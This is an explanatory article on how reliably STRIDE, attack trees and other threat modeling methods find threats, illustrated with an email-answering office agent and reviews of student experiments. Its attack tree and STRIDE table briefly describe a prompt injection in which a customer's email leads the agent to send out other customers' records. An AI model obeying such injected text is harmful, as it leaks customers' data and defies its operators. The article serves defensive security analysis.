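# How reliably structured threat modeling methods find threats in agentic systems

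## Threat modeling methods and how their reliability is measured

Threat modeling means examining a system's design, usually before anyone builds it, to list what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by fifteen practitioners and researchers, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Microsoft first wrote down a procedure for it in 1999, and many others have followed. Two of the best known are STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, and the attack tree, a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it.

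In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of Microsoft's threat modeling method, noted that people use "threat" to mean both the attacker and what might go wrong. It is clearer to use two terms. A threat is a way a system, or something it protects, could be harmed. A threat source is the person, program, fault or event from which a threat arises.

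A list of threats is useful only if it includes the ones that matter, and a company also wants to know that another analyst would produce a similar list. Both concerns have grown as agentic systems have spread. In these systems, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps. Engineers devised threat modeling methods such as STRIDE and attack trees for ordinary programs and networks.

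### The four questions

Much current practice hangs on four questions, which Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on? The answer is a description of the system, often a diagram.
2. What can go wrong? Here the team lists threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team decides on a response to each threat.
4. Did we do a good job? The team looks back over its own work.

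*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why the questions are deliberately worded as they are. The first uses "working on" instead of "building" so that the team focuses on the part it is changing now and doesn't reopen everything already built. "What can go wrong?" avoids a debate about what counts as a threat. The third question allows answers other than a fix, since a company may also remove the feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else.

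STRIDE and attack trees help analysts answer the second question through elicitation, which means listing threats rather than rating or fixing them. The reliability of these methods falls under the fourth question. That question was originally a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats, and had filed and fixed the bugs. Shostack now takes it to cover both effectiveness and efficiency, and suggests that organisations track whether penetration tests (attacks by hired testers), bug bounties and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems over the years. In the manifesto, the question is whether the team did a "good enough" job.

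### A diagram of an office agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads customer e-mail, looks up the customer's records and replies. A staff member gives it tasks, such as answering every message about late deliveries, and the agent reports back.

To answer the first question, analysts often draw a data flow diagram (DFD). It has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the designers' control, processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are the movements of information between the others. The office agent's diagram has two external entities (the customer and the staff member), one process (the agent), one data store (the customer records) and six flows:

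1. the customer's e-mail to the agent
2. the agent's reply to the customer
3. the staff member's task to the agent
4. the agent's report to the staff member
5. the agent's query to the records
6. the records' contents back to the agent

Analysts then add trust boundaries, lines where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. An obvious one separates the customer from everything else, and flows 1 and 2 cross it. A second analyst might put another between the staff member and the agent, because staff paste text from many sources into their tasks. Neither analyst is wrong. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 guide by Microsoft engineers Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, calls trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

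The same guide offers some rules for catching mistakes. Every data store needs a reader and a writer, and data moving between a person and a store must pass through a process. These rules catch omissions but don't specify where to draw trust boundaries, so two analysts can place the boundaries differently before either has named a threat.

### STRIDE, element by element

STRIDE is named after the initials of its six threat types. Each type is the failure of a property the designers want the system to have.

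| No. | Threat type | Property at stake | Example in the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes to the agent under a customer's name |
| 2 | Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a delivery address in the records |
| 3 | Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A staff member denies having given the agent a task |
| 4 | Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent puts one customer's details in a reply to another |
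| 5 | Denial of service | Availability | A flood of e-mail keeps the agent from answering anyone |
| 6 | Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A customer's e-mail gets the agent to do what only staff may order |

The sixth example is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction even though the sender had no authority to give one.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides the technique into four steps: draw a data flow diagram (DFD), match its elements to threat types, elicit the threats, and document them. In the STRIDE per element variant, the analyst uses a fixed table to match elements to threat types.

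| Element | Number in the example | Types to examine | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 2 | S, R | 4 |
| Process | 1 | S, T, R, I, D, E | 6 |
| Data store | 1 | T, I, D | 3 |
| Data flow | 6 | T, I, D | 18 |
| Total | 10 | | 31 |

The analyst now works through 31 pairs of element and threat type. For the customer, the analyst asks whether someone could pose as the customer and whether the customer could later deny having sent a request. The same two questions apply to the staff member. All six threat types apply to the agent, so the analyst's questions include whether someone could alter its standing instructions (tampering) or read other customers' data out of its working memory (information disclosure). The analyst then checks the records, and finally the flows one at a time.

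Each pair may yield several threats or none, depending on what the analyst assumes about the system. For each pair, the analyst can consult a tree of template threats and strike out whatever the assumptions exclude. The book that Scandariato and colleagues used contains twelve such trees. If the company encrypts its connections, for example, the analyst strikes out plain eavesdropping but considers weaknesses in the encryption.

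Four of the six flows never cross the outer trust boundary, and they account for 12 of the 31 pairs. Hernan and colleagues advise spending less effort on flows inside a boundary. They sympathise both with a strict theorist, who would skip these flows because what is inside the boundary is trusted, and with a practitioner, who would reply that anything can fail. Their advice leaves much to the individual analyst's judgment.

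Microsoft's early threat modeling sessions relied on brainstorming, and even experts had trouble making the results complete and repeatable. According to Shostack, the table that replaced brainstorming grew out of Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of past vulnerability reports. The table reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. Shostack does not claim that it is universally valid, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

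Analysts already commonly examine repudiation as well when a data store holds logs. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains that logs are almost always the defence against repudiation, and that an attacker can target them. If the office agent's log were in the records database, the count would be 32. The agent gets the same six STRIDE categories as any other program, and the table alone would not prompt an analyst to ask whether the agent could itself be a threat source.

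Ten elements make a small diagram, since Shostack puts typical Microsoft DFDs at 10 to 150. At the office agent's ratio of pairs to elements, 150 elements would mean 465 pairs. Analysts therefore use reduction, in which one analysis stands for all elements of the same type. Applied fully to the office agent, reduction leaves 14 pairs: two for external entities, six for the process, three for the store and three for the flows. The drawback is that it treats a customer and an employee as the same kind of outsider.

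In STRIDE per interaction, the other main variant, the analyst examines each interaction instead of each part of the system. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, define an interaction as an origin, a destination and what passes between them. The office agent has six, one for each flow. In "customer sends e-mail to agent", for example, the company could deny ever having received a complaint if nothing is logged. This threat is easiest to spot when the analyst considers the sender and receiver together. The variant needs a larger table, and Shostack describes it in his own handbook as "too complex to use without a reference chart handy" (quoted in Mbaka and Tuma, 2022).

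Neither variant proves that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that components which each resist spoofing still resist it when combined. Often a threat appears only then, because the larger system breaks an assumption that the smaller one relied on.

### An attack tree for stolen records

With an attack tree the analyst starts from the other end. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it below, dividing each into smaller steps as far as is useful. Under an OR node any one child is enough. Under an AND node the attacker needs all of them. Here is a tree for the office agent, with invented costs to the attacker:

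- **Customer records leave the company (OR)**
  - A. Bribe a staff member to copy the records: $10,000
  - B. Take the records straight from the store (AND)
    - B1. Get into the company's network: $4,000
    - B2. Obtain the database password: $2,000
  - C. Have the agent send the records (AND)
    - C1. Write an e-mail whose text the agent follows as an instruction: $500
    - C2. Receive the agent's reply (OR)
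      - C2a. Sign up as a new customer: $100
      - C2b. Take over an existing customer's mailbox: $900

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children combined. So C2 costs min(100, 900) = $100, and C costs 500 + 100 = $600. B costs 4,000 + 2,000 = $6,000. The root costs min(10,000, 6,000, 600) = $600, and the cheapest attack combines C1 and C2a.

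The company can now test a defence on paper. If it requires a staff member to approve any reply that contains records, branch C gains a third AND child, tricking the approver. This step might cost $6,500, which would raise the cost of branch C to $7,100. The cheapest attack would then be B, at $6,000, and spending more on securing the agent would not raise that figure. These costs depend heavily on who the attacker is, so Schneier insists on combining the tree with knowledge about attackers. For a contractor who is already on the network, B1 costs nothing, and branch B costs only $2,000.

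Branch C also shows as one attack what a STRIDE analysis lists as two separate threats. In STRIDE, the injected instruction is an elevation of privilege at the agent, and the outgoing reply is an information disclosure on flow 2. The tree omits a flood of e-mail that silences the agent, because that attack has a different goal and needs its own tree.

The arithmetic is exact, but the tree may be incomplete. If nobody had thought of branch C, the same calculation would have put the cheapest attack at $6,000, ten times too high, with no sign of an error. Schneier recommends handing the tree to someone else and repeating this, possibly over several months. In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his handbook, Shostack (2014) suggests asking at every node whether it could happen another way, and using STRIDE as a cross-check. He also shows how easily an outline misleads without the ANDs and ORs. In one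 example about voting machines, a reader cannot tell whether an attacker needs both inside knowledge and inside access, or only one of them.

### Precision, recall and agreement

In 2006 Hernan and colleagues wrote that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. In 2008 Shostack included this among the problems he hoped academics would study. In *ThreMoLIA*, a 2025 proposal for modeling threats to applications built on language models, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov reported that there was still no agreed benchmark. Experimenters have instead used two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems.

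Both measures need a reference list, the set of threats that the experimenters treat as correct. A true positive (TP) is a reported threat that is correct, a false positive (FP) is a reported threat that is not, and a false negative (FN) is a threat on the reference list that the analyst missed. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct. Recall is the share of threats on the reference list that the analyst reported. An analyst who reports every threat they can think of gets high recall and poor precision, and one who reports only a single threat they are sure of gets the reverse.

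In this example, the six numbered threats in the STRIDE table are the reference list for the office agent. The first analyst reports threats 1, 3 and 4, plus one not on the list, for a precision of 3/4 = 0.75 and a recall of 3/6 = 0.5. The second analyst reports threats 2, 5 and 6, plus three not on the list, for a precision of 3/6 = 0.5 and a recall of 3/6 = 0.5.

The two analysts have the same recall but no correct threat in common. If their extra threats also differ, their reports have no overlap. Recall does not measure this overlap, so agreement between analysts has to be measured separately. A simple way is to divide the number of threats that both analysts reported by the number of different threats that either reported, which gives 0/10 for these two. If a third analyst reports threats 1, 4 and 5 and one extra of their own, their recall is also 0.5, but their agreement with the first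 analyst is 2/6, or about 0.33.

A company that pools the first and second analysts' reports covers all six threats, while one that pools the first and third covers four. When agreement is low, relying on a single analyst is risky and hiring a second is worthwhile. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality, because analysts who learned from the same checklist may miss the same threats.

Analysts also rate threats, and some of their agreement on ratings may be due to chance. If two analysts rate the same twenty threats as high or low and agree on fourteen, their agreement is 0.7. If each rates half the threats high, guessing alone would produce agreement of about 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

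### Who decides what a real threat is

All these scores except agreement depend on the reference list. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, two of the researchers first decided together which threats in a published catalogue applied to the system under analysis. They then marked the students' reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. This is good evidence that they marked consistently, but not that two other experts would have drawn up the same list.

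In that study, a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, applied under the stated assumptions and had a realistic description. Students could therefore get no credit for identifying a threat that was new to the catalogue. The catalogue came from a 2006 book, so a list based on it today would not include prompt injection.

Assumptions also change which threats are on the list. One student team assumed unlimited storage, so some denial-of-service threats no longer applied to its system. If the experts assume that the office agent's mail system verifies every sender, threat 1 drops off the list. The analysts' answers stay the same, but the first analyst's recall falls from 0.5 to 2/5 = 0.4 and the second's rises to 3/5 = 0.6.

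Recall also depends on how finely threats are counted. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive analysis of each student team's diagram would contain 214 threats on average. But because the students had used reduction and aimed to give one example of each kind of threat, the researchers counted as missed only the catalogue entries that a team had not illustrated at all. This gave a reference list of about 60 threats per team. Both numbers are defensible, but they produce recall figures that differ severalfold.

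Markers must also decide when two descriptions refer to the same threat, and they may count as errors differences that a working team would ignore. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who deletes an entry from a list of sales computers, so that a salesperson can no longer register sales. They classify this as tampering, but say it could equally be denial of service and tell readers not to worry about the terminology. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as a false positive if it had the right element but the wrong category, or if its description was left blank.

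For the experiment in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato made a separate reference list for each team's diagram. Mbaka and Tuma merged those lists into one and used it for every team in their replication. They did not count missed threats, so the replication gives precision but not recall.

These choices depend on what counts as a real threat. In laboratory studies, a threat usually counts if experts find it plausible. This standard works before a system is built, which is when threat modeling is supposed to happen. But many plausible threats will never be tried by an attacker, and the experts can overlook the same threats as the people whose work they are grading.

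A stricter standard requires someone to carry out the attack successfully, which proves that the threat is real. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the threat isn't real, since the testers may have lacked time or skill. Testers also need a working system to attack.

The third standard is that the threat has already caused an incident. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with thirteen security specialists, two of whom said that incident responders are particularly useful in threat modeling sessions because they know which weaknesses attackers actually abuse. Incident responders rarely have time to attend. Incident records also have their own bias. They cover only attacks that someone noticed, contain little about new kinds of system, and omit every threat that a team foresaw and prevented, so they don't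 show where threat modeling succeeded.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that testers manage to carry out threats 2, 4 and 6 against the office agent, and that only threat 4 has ever happened to a customer:

| Standard for a real threat | Reference list | First analyst's recall | Second analyst's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible to experts | 1 to 6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Demonstrated by attack | 2, 4, 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
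| Seen in an incident | 4 | 1/1 | 0/1 |

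## Controlled experiments with STRIDE

University researchers have run the main experiments on STRIDE with master's students in their own courses. Scandariato and colleagues published the first in 2015, noting that nobody had yet measured how much effort STRIDE takes or how many threats it finds. They called it a descriptive study because every team used STRIDE, with no comparison group. It therefore measured how well the teams did but could not show whether they would have done worse without STRIDE.

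### Ten teams and a publishing system

The study ran for three years in a course at KU Leuven in Belgium, with 57 final-year computer science students. The core data come from the first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams. They looked for threats to a digital publishing system, which a newspaper company would use to produce electronic editions, serve subscribers and place advertisements. The system's documentation was about 50 pages long and included 30 use cases.

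The students first attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of threat modeling training. The teams started work in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home. The researchers told them to assume that the system had no login or access controls, kept no logs and sent its data unencrypted.

Because the whole system was large, the researchers advised each team to pick a part of it. Four teams took the staff side (journalists and managers), three took the outside users (consumers and advertisers), and three analysed everything. Two of the researchers then marked the reports against their catalogue-based reference list and settled disagreements by discussion. The precision and recall of each team follow from the published counts:

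| Team | Part analysed | Diagram elements | Correct | Missed | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | 11 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Staff | 10 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Whole system | 26 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Whole system | 23 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 5 | Outside users | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Outside users | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
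| 7 | Whole system | 23 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 8 | Staff | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 9 | Outside users | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Staff | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Mean | | 14.3 | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

About four in five reported threats were correct, but the average team missed nearly two thirds of the threats on its reference list. The researchers' target was 0.8 for both precision and recall. Average precision just reached it, though ten teams were too few to show statistically that the true figure is above 0.8. Average recall was less than half the target.

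The mean recall of 0.36 overstates how well the typical team did. The median is 0.26, and without team 9 the mean drops to 0.29. Team 9 found 53 of 55 threats and had the smallest diagram, but the researchers found no correlation between diagram size and the number of correct threats across all ten teams. Teams 2, 5 and 10 also had small diagrams, which could have left them more time for the catalogue, but they each found only between 8 and 15 threats. Team 9's reference list wasn't much shorter than the others either, because the length of the lists hardly depended on diagram size.

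Which part of the system a team analysed may have mattered more. Recall averaged 0.62 for the three teams that analysed the outside users, 0.28 for those that analysed the whole system and 0.23 for those that analysed the staff side. But with only three or four teams in each group, the effect of the part can't be separated from the effect of the people. Team 5, one of the three that analysed the outside users, had a recall of only 0.25.

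### Time, difficulty and confidence

The teams spent 25.1 person-hours on average, about half of it finding threats and half writing them up. They found 1.8 correct threats an hour excluding the writing, and 0.9 including it. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that at the faster rate a single analyst would need up to 7 working days to examine every element of the smallest diagram exhaustively, and up to 26 for the largest.

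Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats, but teams whose students found the work harder tended to find more. The correlation between a team's median rating of the difficulty of elicitation and its number of correct threats was 0.81. The researchers suggest that awareness of the difficulty leads to better results. The reverse is also possible, since a team that works through every branch of the catalogue has a harder job than one that stops early.

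Most students rated eliciting threats as only moderately difficult, and in their final exams they seemed unaware of how many they had missed. This is a practical problem because a team has to decide for itself when its list of threats is long enough.

The mistakes varied by threat type. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many wrong threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were too vague to show how the attack would work. Denial of service had the most omissions, with almost three threats missed for each one found. The catalogue has as many as 20 entries for denial of service and 16 for information disclosure, and the researchers had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the students.

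### The third year

In the third year, four teams totaling 16 students wrote requirements for login and access control and added these protections to the design before applying STRIDE. Their diagrams were much larger, averaging 47 elements, and the work took about 74 hours per team. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, while the rate of correct threats fell to 0.5 an hour.

Only one researcher marked these reports, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the results make it less likely that the earlier recall was low because students struggled with the unusual task of analysing a system with no protection at all.

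The third year also allowed a comparison of the students' security requirements before and after STRIDE. Before the analysis, all four teams assumed that some form of login existed, even though the assignment explicitly asked them to specify it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real service. This is encouraging, since the purpose of threat modeling is to improve requirements. But no group reviewed the design again without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with the system.

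### Per element against per interaction

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) describes a controlled experiment in the strict sense. The researchers randomly assigned 27 teams to two variants of STRIDE, with 14 using STRIDE per element and 13 using STRIDE per interaction. Tuma (2021) reprints the article in full in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*.

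The participants were 110 first-year master's students in software engineering who took a course in 2016 or 2017. Four in five rated their security expertise as limited or worse. The students analysed a home monitoring system, in which sensors report events such as smoke to a gateway in the house, and the gateway passes the data to a cloud service that customers can consult. After four hours of lectures, each team had a supervised four-hour session to draw its own diagram and find threats. The supervisors took snapshots of the teams' notes so they could tell if anyone added threats to the written report later.

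In *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, Tuma (2018) expected results to improve as analysts considered more of the system at once, which would favour STRIDE per interaction. Shostack wrote that both variants lead to the same number of threats. The averages in the first two columns of figures went against both expectations. The other two columns come from the 2022 replication by Mbaka and Tuma.

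| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Missed threats | 8.8 | 11.8 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |
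| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Of the three main comparisons in 2018 (precision, recall and correct threats per hour), only recall showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). If the variants were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. The researchers used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each comparison. A stricter analyst would divide that threshold by three, to about 0.017, because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The recall result would then not be significant. The advantage of STRIDE per element is therefore plausible but needed a second test.

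The researchers offer two explanations for it. The per-interaction teams had a more complicated reference table, and they drew larger diagrams, with 41.9 elements on average against 37.4, although this difference was not significant. The larger diagrams did not give them more threats to find. Each team had its own reference list, but the correct and missed threats add up to about 23 per team in both groups. If the larger diagrams did any harm, it was probably by taking up time.

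About 30% of the threats that teams reported were duplicates of others on their own lists, and the researchers left these out of the scores. They attribute some of the duplicates to teams inventing threats to fill every cell of the STRIDE table, which is a risk with any method that requires an answer in each cell.

The 2018 students had higher recall than the earlier Leuven students, 0.62 against 0.36, because their reference lists had about 23 threats instead of about 60. They found fewer correct threats, 14.3 against 21.1. The two studies also measured time differently. The Leuven teams added up the hours of all their members and found 1.8 correct threats an hour. The 2018 teams found 4.35 an hour, but they recorded about three and a half hours in a four-hour session, which must be elapsed time. With four people to a team, their rate was about 1.1 per person-hour, below the Leuven rate.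 Tuma also warns against a direct comparison, because the two studies used different versions of STRIDE per element.

### The 2022 replication

Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with the same home monitoring system and 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. The students watched training videos beforehand and had about two hours for the analysis, half as long as in 2018. They found far fewer correct threats than the 2018 teams. Mbaka and Tuma attributed this to the smaller teams, though the shorter session probably contributed.

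STRIDE per element's small lead in correct threats and speed did not replicate. In the replication, STRIDE per interaction was slightly ahead on both, and on precision as well. None of these differences was significant in either experiment, so the reversal is consistent with chance variation between two variants that perform about equally.

Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent. They had decided to treat precision as equivalent if the groups differed by no more than 0.05, and speed if they differed by no more than half a correct threat an hour. The experiment was too small to establish equivalence on either measure. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in precision, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from roughly 0.21 in favour of STRIDE per element to 0.27 in favour of STRIDE per interaction.

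Some of the variation had little to do with how well teams found threats. Three of the 22 teams produced 120 of the 230 wrong threats. At least one team in each group listed many threats without a description or an assumption, and the marking rules counted every such entry as wrong. Two other teams reported no correct threats. The replication did not test recall, the only main measure on which the variants had differed significantly in 2018. The recall result still rests on a single experiment in which one researcher, Tuma, both drew up the reference lists and marked the reports.

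*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a second 2022 replication, which exists only as a plan. Half of the students would look for threats individually, all using the same diagram and reference list. The other half would rank a given list of threats and propose defences. The study would test whether gender, nationality and educational background affect the results. No one's score would depend on their own diagram or on their teammates, which would remove two weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

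### What students, teams and catalogues can show

Scandariato and colleagues defend their use of students on several grounds. Earlier studies had found that students perform about as well as professionals at some related tasks, such as selecting requirements and estimating how long a project will take. Master's students behave more realistically than first-year students, and students working on projects behave more realistically than those in a classroom. They also consider students a reasonable choice for exploratory work, especially for studying how newcomers respond to a method. The students in their study had a strong incentive as well, because the course projects determined about half of their grade.

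This defence works for some conclusions. The experiments show that people with a few hours of training can apply STRIDE, and that they still overlook a great deal when using a structured checklist. These results are relevant to the companies that assign threat modeling to developers with little security training. But choosing requirements is a different skill from imagining attacks, and none of the experiments included a group of professionals. Tuma and Mbaka note that experts tend to spread their attention more evenly over the six threat types, while beginners concentrate on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Experience might therefore change which threats analysts find as well as how many.

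Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, still lists the reliance on students as a limitation of this line of research. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) sets out a study with practitioners, following a pilot with 41 students, but it covers a different step, judging whether threats already on a list are valid. Studies inside companies provide some of the missing evidence on practitioners, but they usually have no reference list for measuring recall.

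Working in teams is realistic, since guides to threat modeling commonly advise it, but the scores are weak evidence of how well a single analyst would do. A team may find a threat because one member happened to think of it, or drop a correct one because the others talked that member out of it. The published results do not distinguish these cases. All three completed experiments had many teams analyse the same system or parts of it, but none measured agreement by comparing which threats different teams reported.

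The Leuven scoring gave every catalogue entry the same weight. A team that missed several obscure ways of overloading a server lost as much recall as one that missed the same number of ways of stealing subscribers' data. A recall of 0.36 means that 64% of the catalogued threats were missed, but those could have been mostly trivial or mostly serious, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the danger went unnoticed. The 2018 experiment had the same limitation, and its researchers named the importance of the threats found as a subject for later work.

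### Pooling several teams

If one team finds 36% of the threats, a company might ask several teams to analyse the same system and combine their lists. Suppose that each team has a 0.64 chance of missing any given threat, and that the teams' misses are independent, so that one team's miss makes another's no more likely. The chance that all k teams miss the threat is then 0.64 multiplied by itself k times, and the recall of the combined list is

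recall(k) = 1 − 0.64^k

This gives 0.59 for two teams and 0.74 for three. Team 9 raises the mean a lot, though. Using the median recall of 0.26 instead would give 0.45 for two teams and 0.59 for three.

Independence probably fails, because some threats are harder to find than others. If a team has a 0.62 chance of finding each of the easy half of the threats and a 0.10 chance of finding each of the hard half, its average recall is still 0.36, but extra teams spend much of their effort finding the easy threats again.

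| Teams pooled | All threats equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The numbers in the last column are invented, but if teams otherwise work independently, any variation in how hard threats are to find lowers the recall of the combined list. The Leuven results point to such variation. Teams missed almost three denial-of-service threats for each one they found, compared with fewer than two across all threats. They had also attended the same lectures, studied the same worked example and used the same catalogue, which could lead them to overlook the same threats. Colleagues in one company often share training too.

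However, when Scandariato and colleagues reviewed the reports, they found no particular threat that teams repeatedly overlooked. If that held generally, pooling would work nearly as well as the formula predicts. But they checked only two of the six threat types, information disclosure and denial of service, and did not report how many teams found each threat.

Repeated omissions would also be hard to interpret by eye. Team 9 found nearly everything on its list, so very few threats can have been missed by all ten teams. The other nine had such low recall that many of their omissions would coincide by chance. Even if those teams had missed threats independently, each at its own rate, about 12 threats in a list of 60 would have been missed by at least eight of the nine. The impression that no omissions recurred is therefore weak evidence for independence, and 0.59 and 0.74 are better read as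 optimistic estimates than as forecasts.

A company could try to find more threats by making its teams different, for example by giving them different checklists or parts of the system to focus on. Two teams that each find 36% of the threats could together find as much as 72% if their lists did not overlap, or as little as 36% if their lists were identical.

Pooling teams' lists also combines their mistakes. If each Leuven team added 4.9 wrong threats and no two teams made the same mistake, precision would fall from 0.81 to about 0.78 with two independent teams and 0.75 with three, a small loss for the extra recall. The loss would be much larger with teams like those of 2022, whose lists contained about two wrong threats for every correct one.

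## Experiments comparing attack trees and other methods

The STRIDE experiments compared two versions of one method. Other researchers have compared methods that work differently, or have kept the method fixed and changed the material given to analysts. A method can do well in such a comparison in three distinct ways: people using it may report more threats, more correct threats, or the same threats as each other.

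Suppose two teams use method X on the office agent. Each reports ten threats, five of them correct, but the teams have only one correct threat in common. Two other teams use method Y. Each reports six threats, five of them correct, and both teams find the same five. Teams using X report more threats, teams using either method find the same number of correct ones, and teams using Y agree more on which threats they find.

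### Attack trees and misuse cases

A use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done, and a misuse case describes how someone abuses it. For the office agent, "ask about a delivery" is a use case and "obtain another customer's address" is a misuse case. Analysts draw both in the same diagram to show which functions each abuse threatens, while an attack tree breaks an abuse down into steps.

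Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in two experiments with students, published in 2009. The students found more threats with attack trees. Sindre and Opdahl had introduced misuse cases themselves, so any bias towards their own technique would have worked against this result.

Both researchers then joined a follow-up study, *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014), which gave professionals the experimental tasks at their own workplace. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, which the researchers took as confirmation of the earlier result. However, the difference was not statistically significant, according to the literature review in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*. The follow-up is therefore weak confirmation, although it makes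 it somewhat less likely that the earlier result applied only to students.

The practitioners also found different kinds of threat with the two techniques. Misuse cases led them more often to threats associated with early stages of development. This suggests that a team using only attack trees might get a longer list and still miss threats that misuse cases would find. It is unclear how much the lists overlapped, since they could differ in this way and still share most of their entries.

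A higher count also doesn't establish that analysts found more correct threats, because part of the lead may come from how finely each technique divides them. The attack tree for the office agent contains four complete attacks on the customer records. A misuse case diagram might show all four as a single misuse case, "steal customer records". An experimenter who counted entries would then record four threats for the tree and one for the diagram, although both describe the same danger.

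In 2006, Diallo and colleagues applied attack trees, misuse cases and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, to wireless hotspots, and found that none was best overall. Misuse cases were easy to learn but their output was hard to read, while the Common Criteria were complex to learn but easy to analyse.

*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis* comes closer to testing whether analysts agree. A bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Graduate students with no experience of security modeling covered most of the same threats as security experts, on a familiar system with a well-defined scope. But the experiment compared what each group found collectively, and students whose individual lists barely overlapped could still have covered most of the experts' threats between them.

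Much of the recent experimental work on attack trees studies the people who read the trees rather than the analysts who draw them. In *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) tested whether people understand and accept trees that also show the defender's countermeasures. Understanding and acceptance matter if managers and product owners are to use the trees, but they don't show how many threats someone drawing a tree would find.

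### STRIDE, Security Cards and Persona non Grata

A comparison by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute bears more directly on consistency between teams. *Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull et al., 2020) describes how the researchers evaluated three methods in the 2016 fiscal year, using one scenario about aircraft maintenance and another about a swarm of drones. They wanted to know which method best found valid threats while keeping false positives low.

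They chose methods with very different designs:

- STRIDE stood for current practice. The team used a lightweight variant from the Ford Motor Company.
- Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a deck of physical cards for brainstorming. The cards prompt people to think about matters such as an attacker's motives and abilities, and the aim is to get away from checklists.
- Persona non Grata, developed at DePaul University, starts from invented but typical people who misuse the system. Analysts describe such a person's goals and skills first, then work out the likely targets and means of attack.

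For the office agent, a persona might be a salesperson who is about to join a competitor and wants to take the customer list. An analyst imagining this person will quickly think of copying the records, but probably not of a flood of e-mail.

In the comparison, results varied least between teams using Persona non Grata, but those teams found only a limited range of threat types. Teams using Security Cards found the most types, but their results differed widely from team to team. STRIDE had neither the most consistent results nor the widest coverage.

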